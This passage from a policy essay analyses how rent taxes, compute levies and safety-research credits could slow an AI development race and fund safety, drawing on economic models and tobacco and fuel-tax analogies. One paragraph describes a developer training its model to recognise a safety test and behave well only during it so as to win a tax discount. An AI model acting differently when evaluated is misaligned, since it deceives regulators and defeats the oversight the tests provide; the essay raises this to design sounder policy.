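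Actual profit taxes usually change the mix, though not necessarily in the right direction. If a developer can deduct salaries at once but has to spread the cost of chips over several years, the tax favours work that relies more on people than on computing power. Some safety research fits that description, but so does inventing better training methods. Other safety research, such as large-scale testing, needs many chips. A government therefore can't rely on accounting rules for equipment to separate safe work from dangerous work.

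### When would a neutral tax slow research anyway?

A tax that is neutral in theory can still slow a developer that has trouble raising money. Suppose a developer has earned 100 and wants to spend all of it on a new data centre. If a 40 percent tax spreads the deduction for that spending over later years, with interest to make up for the delay, the developer owes 40 now and gets the same value back later. It can still build the whole data centre if it borrows 40 in the meantime, but without a loan it has only 60 to spend.

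Keuschnigg and Ribi, in *Profit Taxation, Innovation, and the Financing of Heterogeneous Firms*, model companies that innovate and then struggle to finance their expansion. They find that taxes that are neutral in standard theory still restrict these companies' investment. An immediate deduction avoids the problem in the data-centre example, because spending the 100 leaves the developer with no taxable profit.

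There is clearer evidence that ordinary profit taxes reduce research. *Profit Taxation, R&D Spending, and Innovation* (Lichter, Löffler and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 changes in local business tax rates to study research-active firms in Germany over two decades. It found that higher rates led to substantially less spending on research and development and fewer patents. The German tax is not a pure rent tax, so this doesn't contradict the theory, but it suggests that an ordinary profit tax could slow AI research somewhat. However, most German companies are not racing for a single large prize. A developer short of money might also cut its safety research before its capability research.

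A neutral tax can also slow a developer whose leaders fear losses that the tax doesn't reduce. Suppose going a month faster would add 10 to a developer's expected profit but also create a 1 percent chance of a disaster in which its leaders might die. If they value avoiding the disaster at 700, their expected personal loss is 7, which is less than the gain of 10, so they go ahead. A 40 percent tax reduces the gain to 6 and leaves the personal loss at 7, so they wait.

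Gan's model leaves out such losses, because a catastrophe costs a lab only its stake in the industry. They are easy to add. Let W be the lab's expected payoff if no catastrophe occurs, and L the additional loss that a catastrophe would cause its leaders. Going faster increases only W, while the danger threatens both W and L, so the hurdle becomes the old one multiplied by

W/(W + L)

If L equals W, this halves the hurdle from about 8.3 to 4.1 percent a month. A 40 percent tax on the whole payoff cuts W by 40 percent and lowers the hurdle further, to 3.1 percent. So the earlier result that a flat tax does not affect speed depends on assuming that labs lose nothing in a catastrophe except money the government would have taxed.

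### When would even a heavy tax fail?

Some developers may want power or prestige more than money. Bova and colleagues note that the prize could include economic power, and Larks observes that many technology executives are politically active and often disagree with one another. A profit tax will not persuade an executive to give up if they want to stop a rival from controlling the most powerful AI.

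A flat tax on money may even encourage such a developer to race, because it can make winning matter more relative to losing. If two-thirds of the prize in Gan's model is power and prestige, only 1 of its 3 units is money. A 50 percent tax on all money then reduces the prize from 3 to 2.5 and each lab's ordinary value from 1 to 0.5. The prize's share rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the hurdle rises to about 10 percent a month.

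A tax on the prize would avoid this but would have a limited effect. Even if the government took all the money in the prize, the power and prestige would still be worth 2, and the prize's share would fall only to 0.4. The hurdle would be 6.8 percent a month, well above the 4.5 percent that a two-thirds tax achieves when the whole prize is money. To slow these developers much more, the government would have to limit what they can do.

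Nobody has measured how much of the prize is money. The share probably varies among the founders who control a developer, the investors who finance it and the researchers who work there. A tax might still slow a developer whose founder cares only about power, if its investors care about profit and refuse to pay for the next data centre. A government could learn something about this share by watching how investment responds to a moderate tax, but a fast takeoff might not leave enough time.

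### What should the tax be based on?

Faivre and Cen recommend choosing the base of a tax according to its purpose. A tax meant to discourage harm should have a base that is close to the harmful activity and that the taxpayer can still reduce. A tax meant to redistribute gains can fall on profits or revenue, even if they aren't closely connected to any particular harm.

By this standard, an excess-profit tax suits only the revenue target. Faivre and Cen write that such taxes "do not price particular externalities at the margin", so an additional harmful act doesn't add to the tax bill. Two developers with the same excess profit owe the same tax, even if one has tested its models carefully and the other has released a model that helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. Preventing another attack would lower either developer's bill only through a deduction for the cost of the safeguard.

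Faivre and Cen still see a use for these taxes in managing the risks of large models. Many of the harms are too widespread to trace to a particular company, and an excess-profit tax would at least collect money from the companies that gain most from building such models. That is a good argument for making these companies help pay for protection, but it doesn't show that the tax would make them safer.

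The government could charge a lower tax rate to developers whose models pass a safety test. If a developer has a profit of 1,000 and passing lowers its rate from 40 to 35 percent, the discount is worth 50. The developer will spend up to 50, after tax, to pass.

However, the discount depends on profit rather than harm. A developer with a profit of 100 would gain only 5 by passing the test, and one losing money would gain nothing, even though its model might be just as dangerous. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk, so the government would have to update it and watch for gaming.

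The discount is also a second instrument, even though it appears on the same tax return. The government can change it without changing the basic rate, and it rewards safety, while the basic rate mainly determines revenue. A single law can therefore contain several instruments in Tinbergen's sense.

The table compares three designs, assuming in each case that the revenue goes into the general budget.

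| Design | Revenue | Pace of the race | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow tax with refunds | Takes a share of rents, but costs the government money while developers make losses | Little change, unless developers fear losses that the tax doesn't touch | No change in the mix of safety and capability research |
| Steep tax on profits above a high threshold, without refunds | Potentially large once a developer wins, but little before then | Slower if the threshold separates the winner from the losers and developers mainly want money | May rise if developers were neglecting safety in order to win, but other causes of neglect remain |
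| Profit tax with a lower rate for passing a safety test | Less than the same tax without the discount | Little change, unless the test also limits speed | Rises at profitable developers if the test is hard to game |

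## How do the instruments in a package help or hinder one another?

A government could combine a rent tax, a compute levy and a tax credit for safety research to capture AI rents, slow racing and increase investment in safety. But the levy would also make safety research more expensive, like everything else that runs on chips, and the credit would cost money and may encourage developers to go faster. The government would therefore have to set the rates together, or let separate agencies correct for one another's side effects.

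### A package of three

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rent tax t, a levy c and a safety credit s have these effects:

revenue = t + 0.5c − 0.5s

slowdown = c − 0.3s

extra safety spending = s − 0.2c

The government wants 20 units of revenue, 10 of slowdown and 10 of extra safety spending. If each agency ignores the other two, the agencies set the tax at 20, the levy at 10 and the credit at 10. Revenue still reaches 20, but only by luck, because the levy raises 5 and the credit costs 5. However, the credit speeds research up by 3, which reduces the slowdown to 7, and the levy discourages 2 units of safety spending, which reduces the increase to 8.

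To reach both targets, the levy c must equal 10 + 0.3s and the credit s must equal 10 + 0.2c. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.94c = 13, so the levy should be about 13.8 and the credit about 12.8. The levy then raises half a unit more than the credit costs, so the rent tax can drop to 19.5.

The rent tax appears only in the revenue equation, so the government can set the levy and the credit first and then use the tax to fill any remaining budget gap. If the tax also changed the pace of research, the government would have to readjust the levy and the credit whenever it changed the tax rate.

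Separate agencies could also find the solution by trial and error. In the table, each agency adjusts its own instrument once a round, assuming the others will leave theirs unchanged.

| Round | Tax | Levy | Credit | Revenue | Slowdown | Extra safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 12 | 20.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 19.5 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 20 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
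| Joint solution | 19.5 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

This works because the side effects are small. The credit's effect on pace (0.3) times the levy's effect on safety spending (0.2) is 0.06, which is the fraction of an error in the levy or the credit that remains after two rounds. If the product were above 1, the errors would grow. With side effects of 1.5 and 0.8, for example, the levy would rise from 10 to 25, 37 and 55, and the credit would rise too. An exact solution would still exist, but the government would have to subsidise computing power and tax safety research.

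Delays can make an agency overcorrect even when the side effects are small. Suppose the credit stays at 10, so the right levy is 13, but the levy takes an extra round to affect research. The agency sees a slowdown of 7 and raises the levy from 10 to 13. It still sees 7 in the next round, so it raises the levy to 16. Later it sees too much slowdown and cuts the levy too far, and the levy keeps swinging between 10 and 16 forever. If the agency corrected only half of the error each time, the swings would die out, but an agency that acts every three months gets only six adjustments in an 18-month takeoff.

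### Does safer research lead to faster research?

The credit speeds up research in this example because developers that feel safer may take more risks. In Gan's model, raising safety effort to 25 percent of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe to 53.6 percent, even though the labs respond with more research. If they had kept research at 50 percent, the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent by the model's formulas, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

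Gan also examines what happens if safety research becomes more productive, perhaps because the government funds better tools, while safety effort stays the same.

| Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe if research stays at 50%, % | Research chosen by racing labs, % | Probability after labs respond, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 1.25 times | 63 | 61 | 66 |
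| 1.5 times | 51 | 78 | 59 |
| 2 times | 32 | 95 | 44 |

Labs offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by racing faster, because once safety research has removed much of the danger, another month of delay prevents less harm. Unproductive safety research doesn't slow the labs either. When it is three-quarters as productive as in the baseline, labs learn too little from a month's delay to justify waiting, so they raise research to 95 percent and the probability of catastrophe reaches 89 percent.

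These responses are probably too strong, because the labs in Gan's model lose no revenue when they neglect their customers. Even so, more safety effort lowers the risk in every case Gan reports, so a credit is worth having even if the race doesn't slow, though it achieves less.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. It finds that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In the model, a firm can safely go as fast as safety knowledge advances, so faster safety progress raises the safe speed and reduces the firm's gain from exceeding it.

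In the earlier example, where safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, pacing requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5. If the hazard is only 0.4, the firms will race. If safety knowledge advances at three-quarters of top speed instead, the requirement drops to 0.25 and pacing becomes possible. Racing also remains possible, so the firms still need some reason to trust each other.

The disagreement comes down to whether a perfectly safe speed exists. Nobody has shown that one does, so a government would be prudent to assume that a safety credit speeds up research at least a little.

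The government could avoid the problem by replacing the levy with a legal limit on capability research. A binding limit would stop a developer that feels safer from going any faster. It also wouldn't raise the price of the chips that safety research needs. In the worked example, both side effects would disappear and a credit of 10 would be enough. But the limit would raise no money unless the government auctioned permits, so the rent tax would have to rise from 19.5 to 25. Inspectors would also have to distinguish capability research from safety research.

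### More competitors and smaller profits

A government could reduce rents directly by making the industry more competitive, for example by blocking mergers or breaking up large developers. Customers would pay less, and the government would have less profit to tax. But the policy might also add labs to the race.

In Gan's model, the effect of an extra lab depends on whether the industry's total danger grows with the number of labs. The baseline assumes that, at a given pace, it doesn't. With an extra lab, each lab then creates a smaller share of the danger, ignores a larger share, and has one more rival to beat to the prize. The last column applies Gan's formula for an alternative version in which every lab brings the same amount of danger, so a fourth lab adds a third to the total.

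| Number of labs | Hurdle with fixed total danger, % a month | Research, % of computing power | Hurdle with fixed danger per lab, % a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95 | 8.0 |

If the danger per lab is fixed, adding a fourth competitor slightly lowers the threshold at which each lab would accept a month's delay, because four labs share the same market and the prize is a smaller part of what is at stake. The industry still becomes more dangerous in all the cases Gan calculates, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

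Competition may also shrink the prize, which would slow the race. With four labs and fixed total danger, the prize would have to fall by about 37 percent, from 3 times a lab's ordinary value to 1.9 times, to bring the hurdle back to 8.3 percent. If competition reduced ordinary value by the same proportion, the smaller prize wouldn't offset the extra racer at all.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed.

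When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

That critical number also matters for the compute levy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether AGI becomes more or less likely to end in disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may make the outcome safer because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. A levy in such an industry could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Jensen and colleagues' condition for a levy to improve safety implies a similar risk.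 Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

More competition could also weaken promises developers have already made. Anthropic revised its safety policy in early 2026 and now promises to delay dangerous models only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An antitrust policy that narrowed the gaps between developers would make this exception more likely to apply.

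Competition can also be too weak. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release products too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait for rivals to test the market, so that too few enter.

A rent tax makes it easier for a government to tolerate a concentrated industry, since the public gets some of the extra profit. But it doesn't lower the price customers pay. If a monopolist charges 30 for a service that costs 10, a 40 percent tax collects 8 of the 20 in profit, and the customer still pays 30. A government that also wants low prices has a fourth target, and under the Tinbergen rule it needs a fourth instrument.

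Antitrust law can also discourage useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter labs from working together on safety. Gan recommends treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but warns that even a narrow exemption might do some harm. A limit imposed by law would reduce the antitrust risk, because labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

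### What happens to the revenue when a levy works?

A levy that slows research also reduces the computing power it can tax. The revenue lost depends on how strongly developers respond. Suppose they spend 100 on computing power for research before the levy. In the weak case, doubling the price cuts the computing power they use to half, and in the strong case to a quarter.

| Levy, % of price | Weak response: use, % of original | Weak response: revenue | Strong response: use, % of original | Strong response: revenue |
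|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67 | 33 | 44 | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 300 | 25 | 75 | 6 | 19 |
| 550 | 15 | 85 | 2 | 13 |

In the weak case, revenue keeps rising with the levy, but more and more slowly. In the strong case, revenue peaks at a levy of 100 percent, and a finance ministry seeking revenue would oppose a higher one even if curbing the race required it. This is a good reason to put the levy under an agency with no revenue target.

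The worked example assumed that each point of the levy always raises 0.5. If a levy of 13.8 raised 4.5 instead of 6.9, the rent tax would have to rise from 19.5 to about 21.9. The government can raise it without affecting pace or safety only if the rent tax is close to neutral.

A levy's effect on its base may be hard to notice in a growing industry. If developers' use of computing power would otherwise quadruple in a year, a levy that halves that year's use still leaves them using twice as much as before. Revenue would still grow, so rising revenue doesn't prove that a levy has failed.

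### Would a government slow an industry that funds it?

A government that relies on AI profits may hesitate to slow the companies that earn them. In July 2026 OpenAI was in very early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A 40 percent rent tax would create a larger but less immediate interest, because share prices can fall the day the government announces a limit, while tax payments fall later.

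Tobacco is an example of such a conflict. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states for the cost of treating smokers. In 2003 an Illinois judge awarded smokers $10.1 billion from Philip Morris for misleading them about "light" cigarettes, and required the company to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. Philip Morris said the bond might cause it to miss a payment of about $2.5 billion to the states.

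Thirty-seven attorneys general responded by asking the judge to set the bond at a level that would avoid "any adverse effect on payments to the states", according to the Washington State Attorney General. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris* put California's potential loss alone at $330.7 million. The Herald-Standard reported that some states had already spent the money, while others had postponed selling bonds backed by future payments. The Illinois Supreme Court later cut the bond almost in half.

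Dependence on the payments put the attorneys general on the company's side in a dispute with its customers. They didn't ask for weaker rules on smoking, however, and their brief also sought protection for the Illinois smokers.

State ownership of tobacco companies provides more evidence, though it is mixed. Ethiopia signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2004 but took 11 years to pass the law implementing it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* names the government's ownership of the country's only tobacco producer as one cause of the delay. People interviewed in Bangladesh for *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* linked the industry's favourable tax treatment to the senior officials who sat on a tobacco company's board.

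On the other hand, private owners may sell harmful products more aggressively. The Examination, a health news organisation, reports that cigarette consumption boomed in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their tobacco monopolies without effective controls. FinChannel describes a report that found no clear differences in health policy between countries with and without significant state ownership. Such comparisons can easily miss an effect because the countries differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a financial interest needn't determine policy.

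Governments have also been both owners and regulators in oil and banking. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, the commentator scenarica argues that such governments have usually behaved as passive investors and let their interest as owners outweigh their duty as regulators. In this account, the arrangements mostly worked because the two interests coincided. A solvent bank is good for both its shareholders and its regulator, whereas a slower AI developer may be safer but less profitable.

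Over a long enough period, however, the interests may coincide in AI as well. In Gan's baseline, a common rule delays the labs' final payoff by 51 months but raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 94 percent. After discounting for the delay, a tax on that payoff would still be worth about 3.3 times as much under the common rule. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent rather than 75, the tax would be worth about a fifth more under the rule. So a patient finance ministry should want a slower race. A minister who expects to leave office in four years might not, because only the fast race would bring in revenue within that time.

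A government's temptation to protect an industry it taxes also depends on how much of its revenue the industry supplies. Tobacco once supplied over 7 percent of China's government revenue, according to *Do health policy advisors know what the public wants?*. A tax that raised $20 billion a year from AI would supply less than 1 percent of US federal revenue. The temptation to protect AI companies would become serious only if their profits grew enormously or taxes on those profits replaced much of the income tax.

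A government could limit the problem by saving the money. Suppose it has a fund worth 400, adds 20 a year from AI revenue and spends 3 percent of the fund each year. If a pause in AI development stops the payments for a year, the next year's spending is only 0.6 lower than it would have been. The fund should hold few shares in AI companies, because a pause would reduce their value as well. If the government owns such shares, non-voting ones would keep officials off company boards. Tech Policy Press proposes that any public stake come with a rule against exempting the company from antitrust, liability or safety law.

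### Should the government reserve the money for safety?

If the levy is reserved for safety research, the companies that create the danger would pay for reducing it. This also protects long projects from annual budget cuts, but it ties the levy and research funding together.

Suppose the law in the worked example required the levy to pay for the safety credit exactly, so that the two rates were always equal. A slowdown of 10 would then require both rates to be 14.3, and safety spending would rise by 11.4, slightly above its target of 10. But if the government later wanted a slowdown of 20, both rates would have to be 28.6, and safety spending would rise by 22.9, though its target was still 10. With separate rates, a levy of 24.5 and a credit of 14.9 would reach both targets.

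Revenue reserved for safety research may also disappear when researchers need it most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that pauses after getting ahead of safety knowledge remains in danger until that knowledge catches up. A levy on capability research would raise almost nothing during the pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, but if a lack of money halved that speed, the dangerous period would last twice as long.

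Reserving levy revenue for AI safety research may add little to total funding. If a government already spends 5 on AI safety and reserves 6 from the levy, it can withdraw the original 5, leaving researchers with only 1 more.

The recipients may also come to defend the industry. In the Philip Morris case, the attorneys general cited the interests of young people who benefited from state programmes (News On 6, *Attorneys general ask judge to lower Philip Morris bond*). Much of Oklahoma's share paid for health programmes. Safety researchers funded by a levy would have a similar reason to worry about a pause in AI research.

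It seems better for the legislature to fund safety research with a fixed sum from the general budget, approved for about five years. This gives researchers most of the security of reserved revenue without tying their funding to how fast developers go. If a legislature will only pass a levy reserved for safety research, that is still better than leaving the research unfunded.

### The order of introduction

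The government should have measurement in place before it sets any of the rates. It can't collect a levy on research without records of how developers use their chips, and it can't pay a safety credit sensibly without audits. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that better information may also slow the race by itself, at least if developers trust each other enough.

The government should also pass the rent tax before investors commit their money, even though the tax would raise little at first. If the law refunded losses, the government would have to budget for several expensive years.

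A legislature would be wise to settle the rules on the pace of AI development before the rent tax brings in much money. Once it relies on tax revenue from AI profits, it would find it harder to vote for a levy or limit to slow development.

The levy and the credit should start together if possible. At the rates from the worked example, the credit alone would speed up research by 3.8 units, while the levy alone would cut safety spending by 2.8. If the government can manage only one at a time, the credit should come first if a takeoff is far off, because safety research takes years to produce results. If a takeoff is near, the levy should come first, because slowing the takeoff is more urgent.

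If the government announced both instruments long before they took effect, developers would rush to train models before the levy began and postpone safety projects until they could claim the credit. The government could avoid this by applying both from the day it announced them.

Policies to increase competition between frontier labs should wait until a common rule is in force. In Gan's baseline, the pace of research under such a rule doesn't depend on the number of labs, so competition could lower prices without speeding it up. But if each new lab added its own danger, the government would need to tighten the rule as labs entered.

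## When are fewer instruments than targets good enough?

A government may lack the votes or the staff to introduce a rent tax, a compute levy and a safety credit together. It can sometimes manage with fewer instruments, for example if it doesn't mind exceeding some of its targets, or if one tax has several parts that it can adjust separately. Uncertainty about how well each instrument works, however, is usually a reason to use more of them.

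### Targets that are minimums

The Tinbergen rule assumes that a government wants to hit each target exactly. Often it only wants to reach a minimum for each, such as 20 units of revenue and 10 units of slowdown. In the earlier example with a profit tax and a compute levy, either tax alone could meet both minimums at a high enough rate.

| Settings | Revenue | Slowdown | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
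| Profit tax 50 | 50 | 10 | 30 of revenue |
| Compute levy 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 of slowdown |
| Profit tax 16.7 and compute levy 6.7 | 20 | 10 | None |

If a policy raises too much revenue, the government can cut other taxes. It can't as easily compensate people for useful technology that arrives late because research slowed four times as much as intended. A single strong instrument is therefore more acceptable when it overshoots on revenue than when it overshoots on slowing research.

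One instrument can meet several targets only if it moves all of them in the right direction. In the package of three, the levy reduces safety spending, so no levy could meet a minimum for safety. If the government set a legal limit on research and auctioned permits for it, it might meet the minimums for both pace and revenue, but it would have to accept whatever price developers bid.

Sometimes the instruments a government already needs will also meet another target. In Gan's scenario, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 5.8 percent without any extra safety effort. A government needs a second instrument to reduce that risk only if it finds 5.8 percent too high.

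### One tax with several parts

The profit tax with a safety discount, described earlier, is really two instruments. Suppose the discount now grows with a developer's score on a safety test, up to a maximum of 100 points. The tax rate on profits is 40 percent for a score of zero and falls by 1 percentage point for every 10 points scored, so a developer owes

(0.40 − 0.001 × score) × profit

The formula affects two decisions. The overall rate determines how much a developer keeps from an extra dollar of profit, and the discount determines how much it gains from a higher score. A developer with a profit of 1,000 and a score of 50 pays 350. It keeps 65 cents of each extra dollar, and raising its score by 10 points would reduce its payment by 10.

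| Change to the tax | Revenue from this developer | Reward for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the basic rate by 1 percentage point | +10 | No change |
| Raise the discount for a perfect score by 1 percentage point | −5 | +1 |

The government can strengthen the incentive for safety without losing revenue by raising the discount by 2 points and the basic rate by 1 point. It could also add a profit threshold to reduce the winner's prize. One tax law could then affect revenue, safety and the pace of development, at least for profitable developers.

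The scheme fails if developers can raise their scores without making their models safer. Suppose better safeguards cost a developer 8 after tax and add 10 points, which save it 10 in tax. It gains 2. But it could instead train its model to recognise the test and behave well only during it. If that costs 2 and adds the same 10 points, the developer gains 8. The government loses as much revenue as it would if the developer had added the safeguards, but gets no extra safety.

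The discount then affects only revenue, just like the basic rate, so the two parts of the tax amount to one instrument. A larger discount wouldn't help, because it would reward cheating as much as real improvement.

Inspections could restore the incentive. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, a fine of more than 60 makes cheating cost more on average than the safeguards. If they catch only one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 600, which is nearly all of this developer's after-tax profit. Either way, the government needs inspectors who understand the models, so having a single tax return saves less on administration than it seems to.

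### When effects are uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the government knows how strongly each instrument works. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) found that when the government doesn't know this, the best policy generally uses every available instrument, even if there is only one target.

Consider a single levy first. Each point slows research by an uncertain amount with an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The government wants a slowdown of T and chooses the levy x that makes the average squared miss as small as possible. Leaving out surprises that the levy doesn't affect, the average squared miss is

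(mx − T)² + s²x²

The first part is the gap between the average result and the target. The second part is the spread of possible results, which grows with the levy because every extra point adds to the uncertainty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (T/m) / (1 + s²/m²)

A government certain of the effect would choose a levy of T/m, but uncertainty makes the best levy smaller. If T is 10, m is 1 and s is 0.5, the best levy is 8 instead of 10, which lowers the average squared miss from 25 to 20. If s is 1, the best levy is 5. A speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024) describes Brainard's paper as an argument for central banks to respond more cautiously when they are unsure how powerful monetary policy is.

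Now suppose the government has a second instrument that is equally strong and equally uncertain, but for unrelated reasons. It should set each at about 4.4. The average squared miss falls to 11.1, because an error in one instrument often offsets an error in the other, much as a mixed portfolio protects an investor. With n such instruments, the average squared miss is

T² / (1 + n × m²/s²)

A third instrument lowers it from 11.1 to 7.7, and a fourth lowers it to 5.9. Each addition helps less than the one before, but running another programme may cost just as much. If that cost were equivalent to 5 on this scale, the government should stop at two instruments.

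The benefit also disappears if the errors have a common cause. A levy on computing power and a limit on it both depend on research needing a lot of chips. If developers found a way to do the same research with far fewer, both would become weaker at once, so adding the limit to the levy would give the government little protection.

Brainard's case for a smaller dose is less convincing when the danger is a catastrophe, because the squared miss treats too much slowdown as just as bad as too little. If the government wants a minimum slowdown instead of an exact one, the same uncertainty can justify a much larger dose. Suppose it wants to be 90 percent sure of a slowdown of at least 10. If the levy's strength is normally distributed with the same average of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5, the levy has to be about 28, not 8.

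### One tax for several problems

Governments often use an existing tax for several purposes because a new one takes so much effort to introduce. Britain, for example, defended its high fuel tax as a way to reduce pollution, congestion and accidents, and to raise revenue. Parry and Small, in *Does Britain or The United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?*, worked out the best single rate for all these purposes. They thought this was worth doing because fuel taxes are simple to administer, while better-targeted charges are more complex to administer and often meet stiff political opposition.

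Their results, in US cents per gallon at prices from 2000, divide the best rate into its components:

| Component | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 5 | 5 |
| Local air pollution | 16 | 17 |
| Congestion | 29 | 61 |
| Accidents | 24 | 21 |
| Raising revenue | 26 | 23 |
| Effect of reduced congestion on work | 1 | 7 |
| Best single rate | 101 | 134 |
| Actual rate at the time | 40 | 280 |

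The fuel tax is a good match only for carbon dioxide, which is one of the smallest components. Congestion and accidents depend on how far people drive. When fuel costs more, people drive less, but they also buy more efficient cars, which clog the roads just as much.

In the United States, each extra mile driven costs other drivers about 3.5 cents in congestion, or 79 cents a gallon at 22.6 miles per gallon. But Parry and Small estimate that only 40 percent of the fuel people save in response to a fuel tax comes from driving less, so the congestion benefit is about 32 cents a gallon. Adjusting for the tax's narrow base lowers this to 29 cents.

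A government that assumed driving falls as fast as fuel use, and ignored the rest of the tax system, would set the tax much too high. Under those assumptions, Parry and Small would have recommended 176 cents for the United States and 348 for Britain. Raising the American tax to its best rate would produce a gain worth 7.4 percent of pre-tax spending on fuel, but raising it to 176 cents would produce a gain of only 1.9 percent.

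A tax on distance does better than a fuel tax. In the United States, the best distance tax, about 14 cents a mile, would produce a gain of 28.4 percent, nearly four times the gain from the best fuel tax. In Britain, replacing the fuel tax with a distance tax that raised the same revenue would produce a larger gain than any change in the fuel tax rate. The distance tax still has to serve several purposes, but its base is more closely tied to the largest problems. When a government can have only one tax, choosing what to tax may matter more than setting the best rate.

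A compute levy has a weakness similar to that of the fuel tax. Developers could respond by doing less research or by doing the same research with fewer chips. If only 40 percent of the fall in computing power came from doing less research, a given slowdown would require a fall two and a half times as large as if all of it did. The AI equivalent of a distance tax would be a charge on each advance in capability, but there is no equivalent of an odometer for measuring capability.

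Political resistance may limit even a simple tax. Parry and Small estimate that the United States should have raised its gasoline tax by 61 cents a gallon. A major effort by the Clinton administration in 1993 raised it by 4 cents.

### How much does a second instrument add?

In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) estimated the cost of relying on a single instrument for climate policy. They modelled American electricity generation with two kinds of market failure. Power companies don't pay for their carbon dioxide emissions, and companies that develop renewable energy keep only half the value of what they learn, because others can use the knowledge. The table shows what each policy would cost if the government used it alone to cut emissions by 4.8 percent.

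| Single policy | Cost compared with an emissions price |
|---|---|
| Price on emissions | 1.00 |
| Standard for average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.41 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 1.61 |
| Minimum share of renewables | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewables research | 12.49 |

These costs exclude the environmental benefits, which are the same in every row. The emissions price is $7 a ton and costs the economy about $240 million a year. Fischer and Newell then combined a lower price of $4.50 with a subsidy for half of research costs and a small subsidy for early renewable production, which helps companies learn by doing. The combination cut emissions by the same amount and produced a net gain of $40 million a year.

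The combination is therefore better than the emissions price alone by $280 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of the model's electricity spending. The research subsidy alone would cost about $2.7 billion a year more than the emissions price alone, so choosing the right first instrument matters nearly ten times as much here as adding the other two.

Research subsidies do badly alone because they give power companies no reason to burn less coal today. Almost all the emissions cuts have to wait until renewables become cheaper, which requires the government to pay 88 percent of research costs and companies to do about forty times as much research. Depending on Fischer and Newell's assumptions, research subsidies cost about 3.5 to 44 times as much as an emissions price, but they are the most expensive choice in every case.

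Fischer, Newell and Preonas (2014) reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up, *Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector*, which added the possibility that consumers undervalue energy efficiency. The emissions price was still the most cost-effective single policy, and support for research was a useful complement. But ambitious targets or subsidies for renewables seemed unlikely to help once the emissions price was high enough. An extra instrument is worth having when it corrects a problem that the others don't address, and may otherwise be wasteful.

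By analogy, a credit for safety research would be a poor substitute for acting on the pace of AI development, but could be a good addition to it. In Gan's scenario, too, a common rule reduces the risk far more than doubling the productivity of safety research does. The analogy is loose, because Fischer and Newell studied modest emissions cuts from gradual improvements in existing technology. They expected research to matter more where deep cuts depend on breakthroughs, and safety research may also need breakthroughs.

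### When an instrument is missing or too weak

Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, argue that when a government can't use the instrument that suits a problem best, using several instruments for that problem can be the best available policy. They describe two such situations. In one, there are several market failures and the government can correct only some at a time. In the other, the government faces a constraint it can't remove, often a political one.

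Both situations could arise in AI. For example, mandatory testing can partly make up for damages that a bankrupt developer couldn't pay. A legislature might also refuse to approve a levy above 5 when the three-instrument package calls for 13.8. A safety credit of 11 would then still meet the safety target, but the slowdown would be only 1.7 instead of 10. The government would need a fourth instrument, such as a limit on the largest training runs, to achieve the rest of the slowdown.

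This argument could excuse almost any set of overlapping policies, but Bennear and Stavins warn that their theory doesn't justify every combination in use. The economist Arik Levinson quotes their observation that several instruments are "the norm, rather than the exception". In *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, Bennear (2024) writes that the earlier paper covered energy efficiency, toxic chemicals and fisheries, and that little research supported the combinations governments had chosen.

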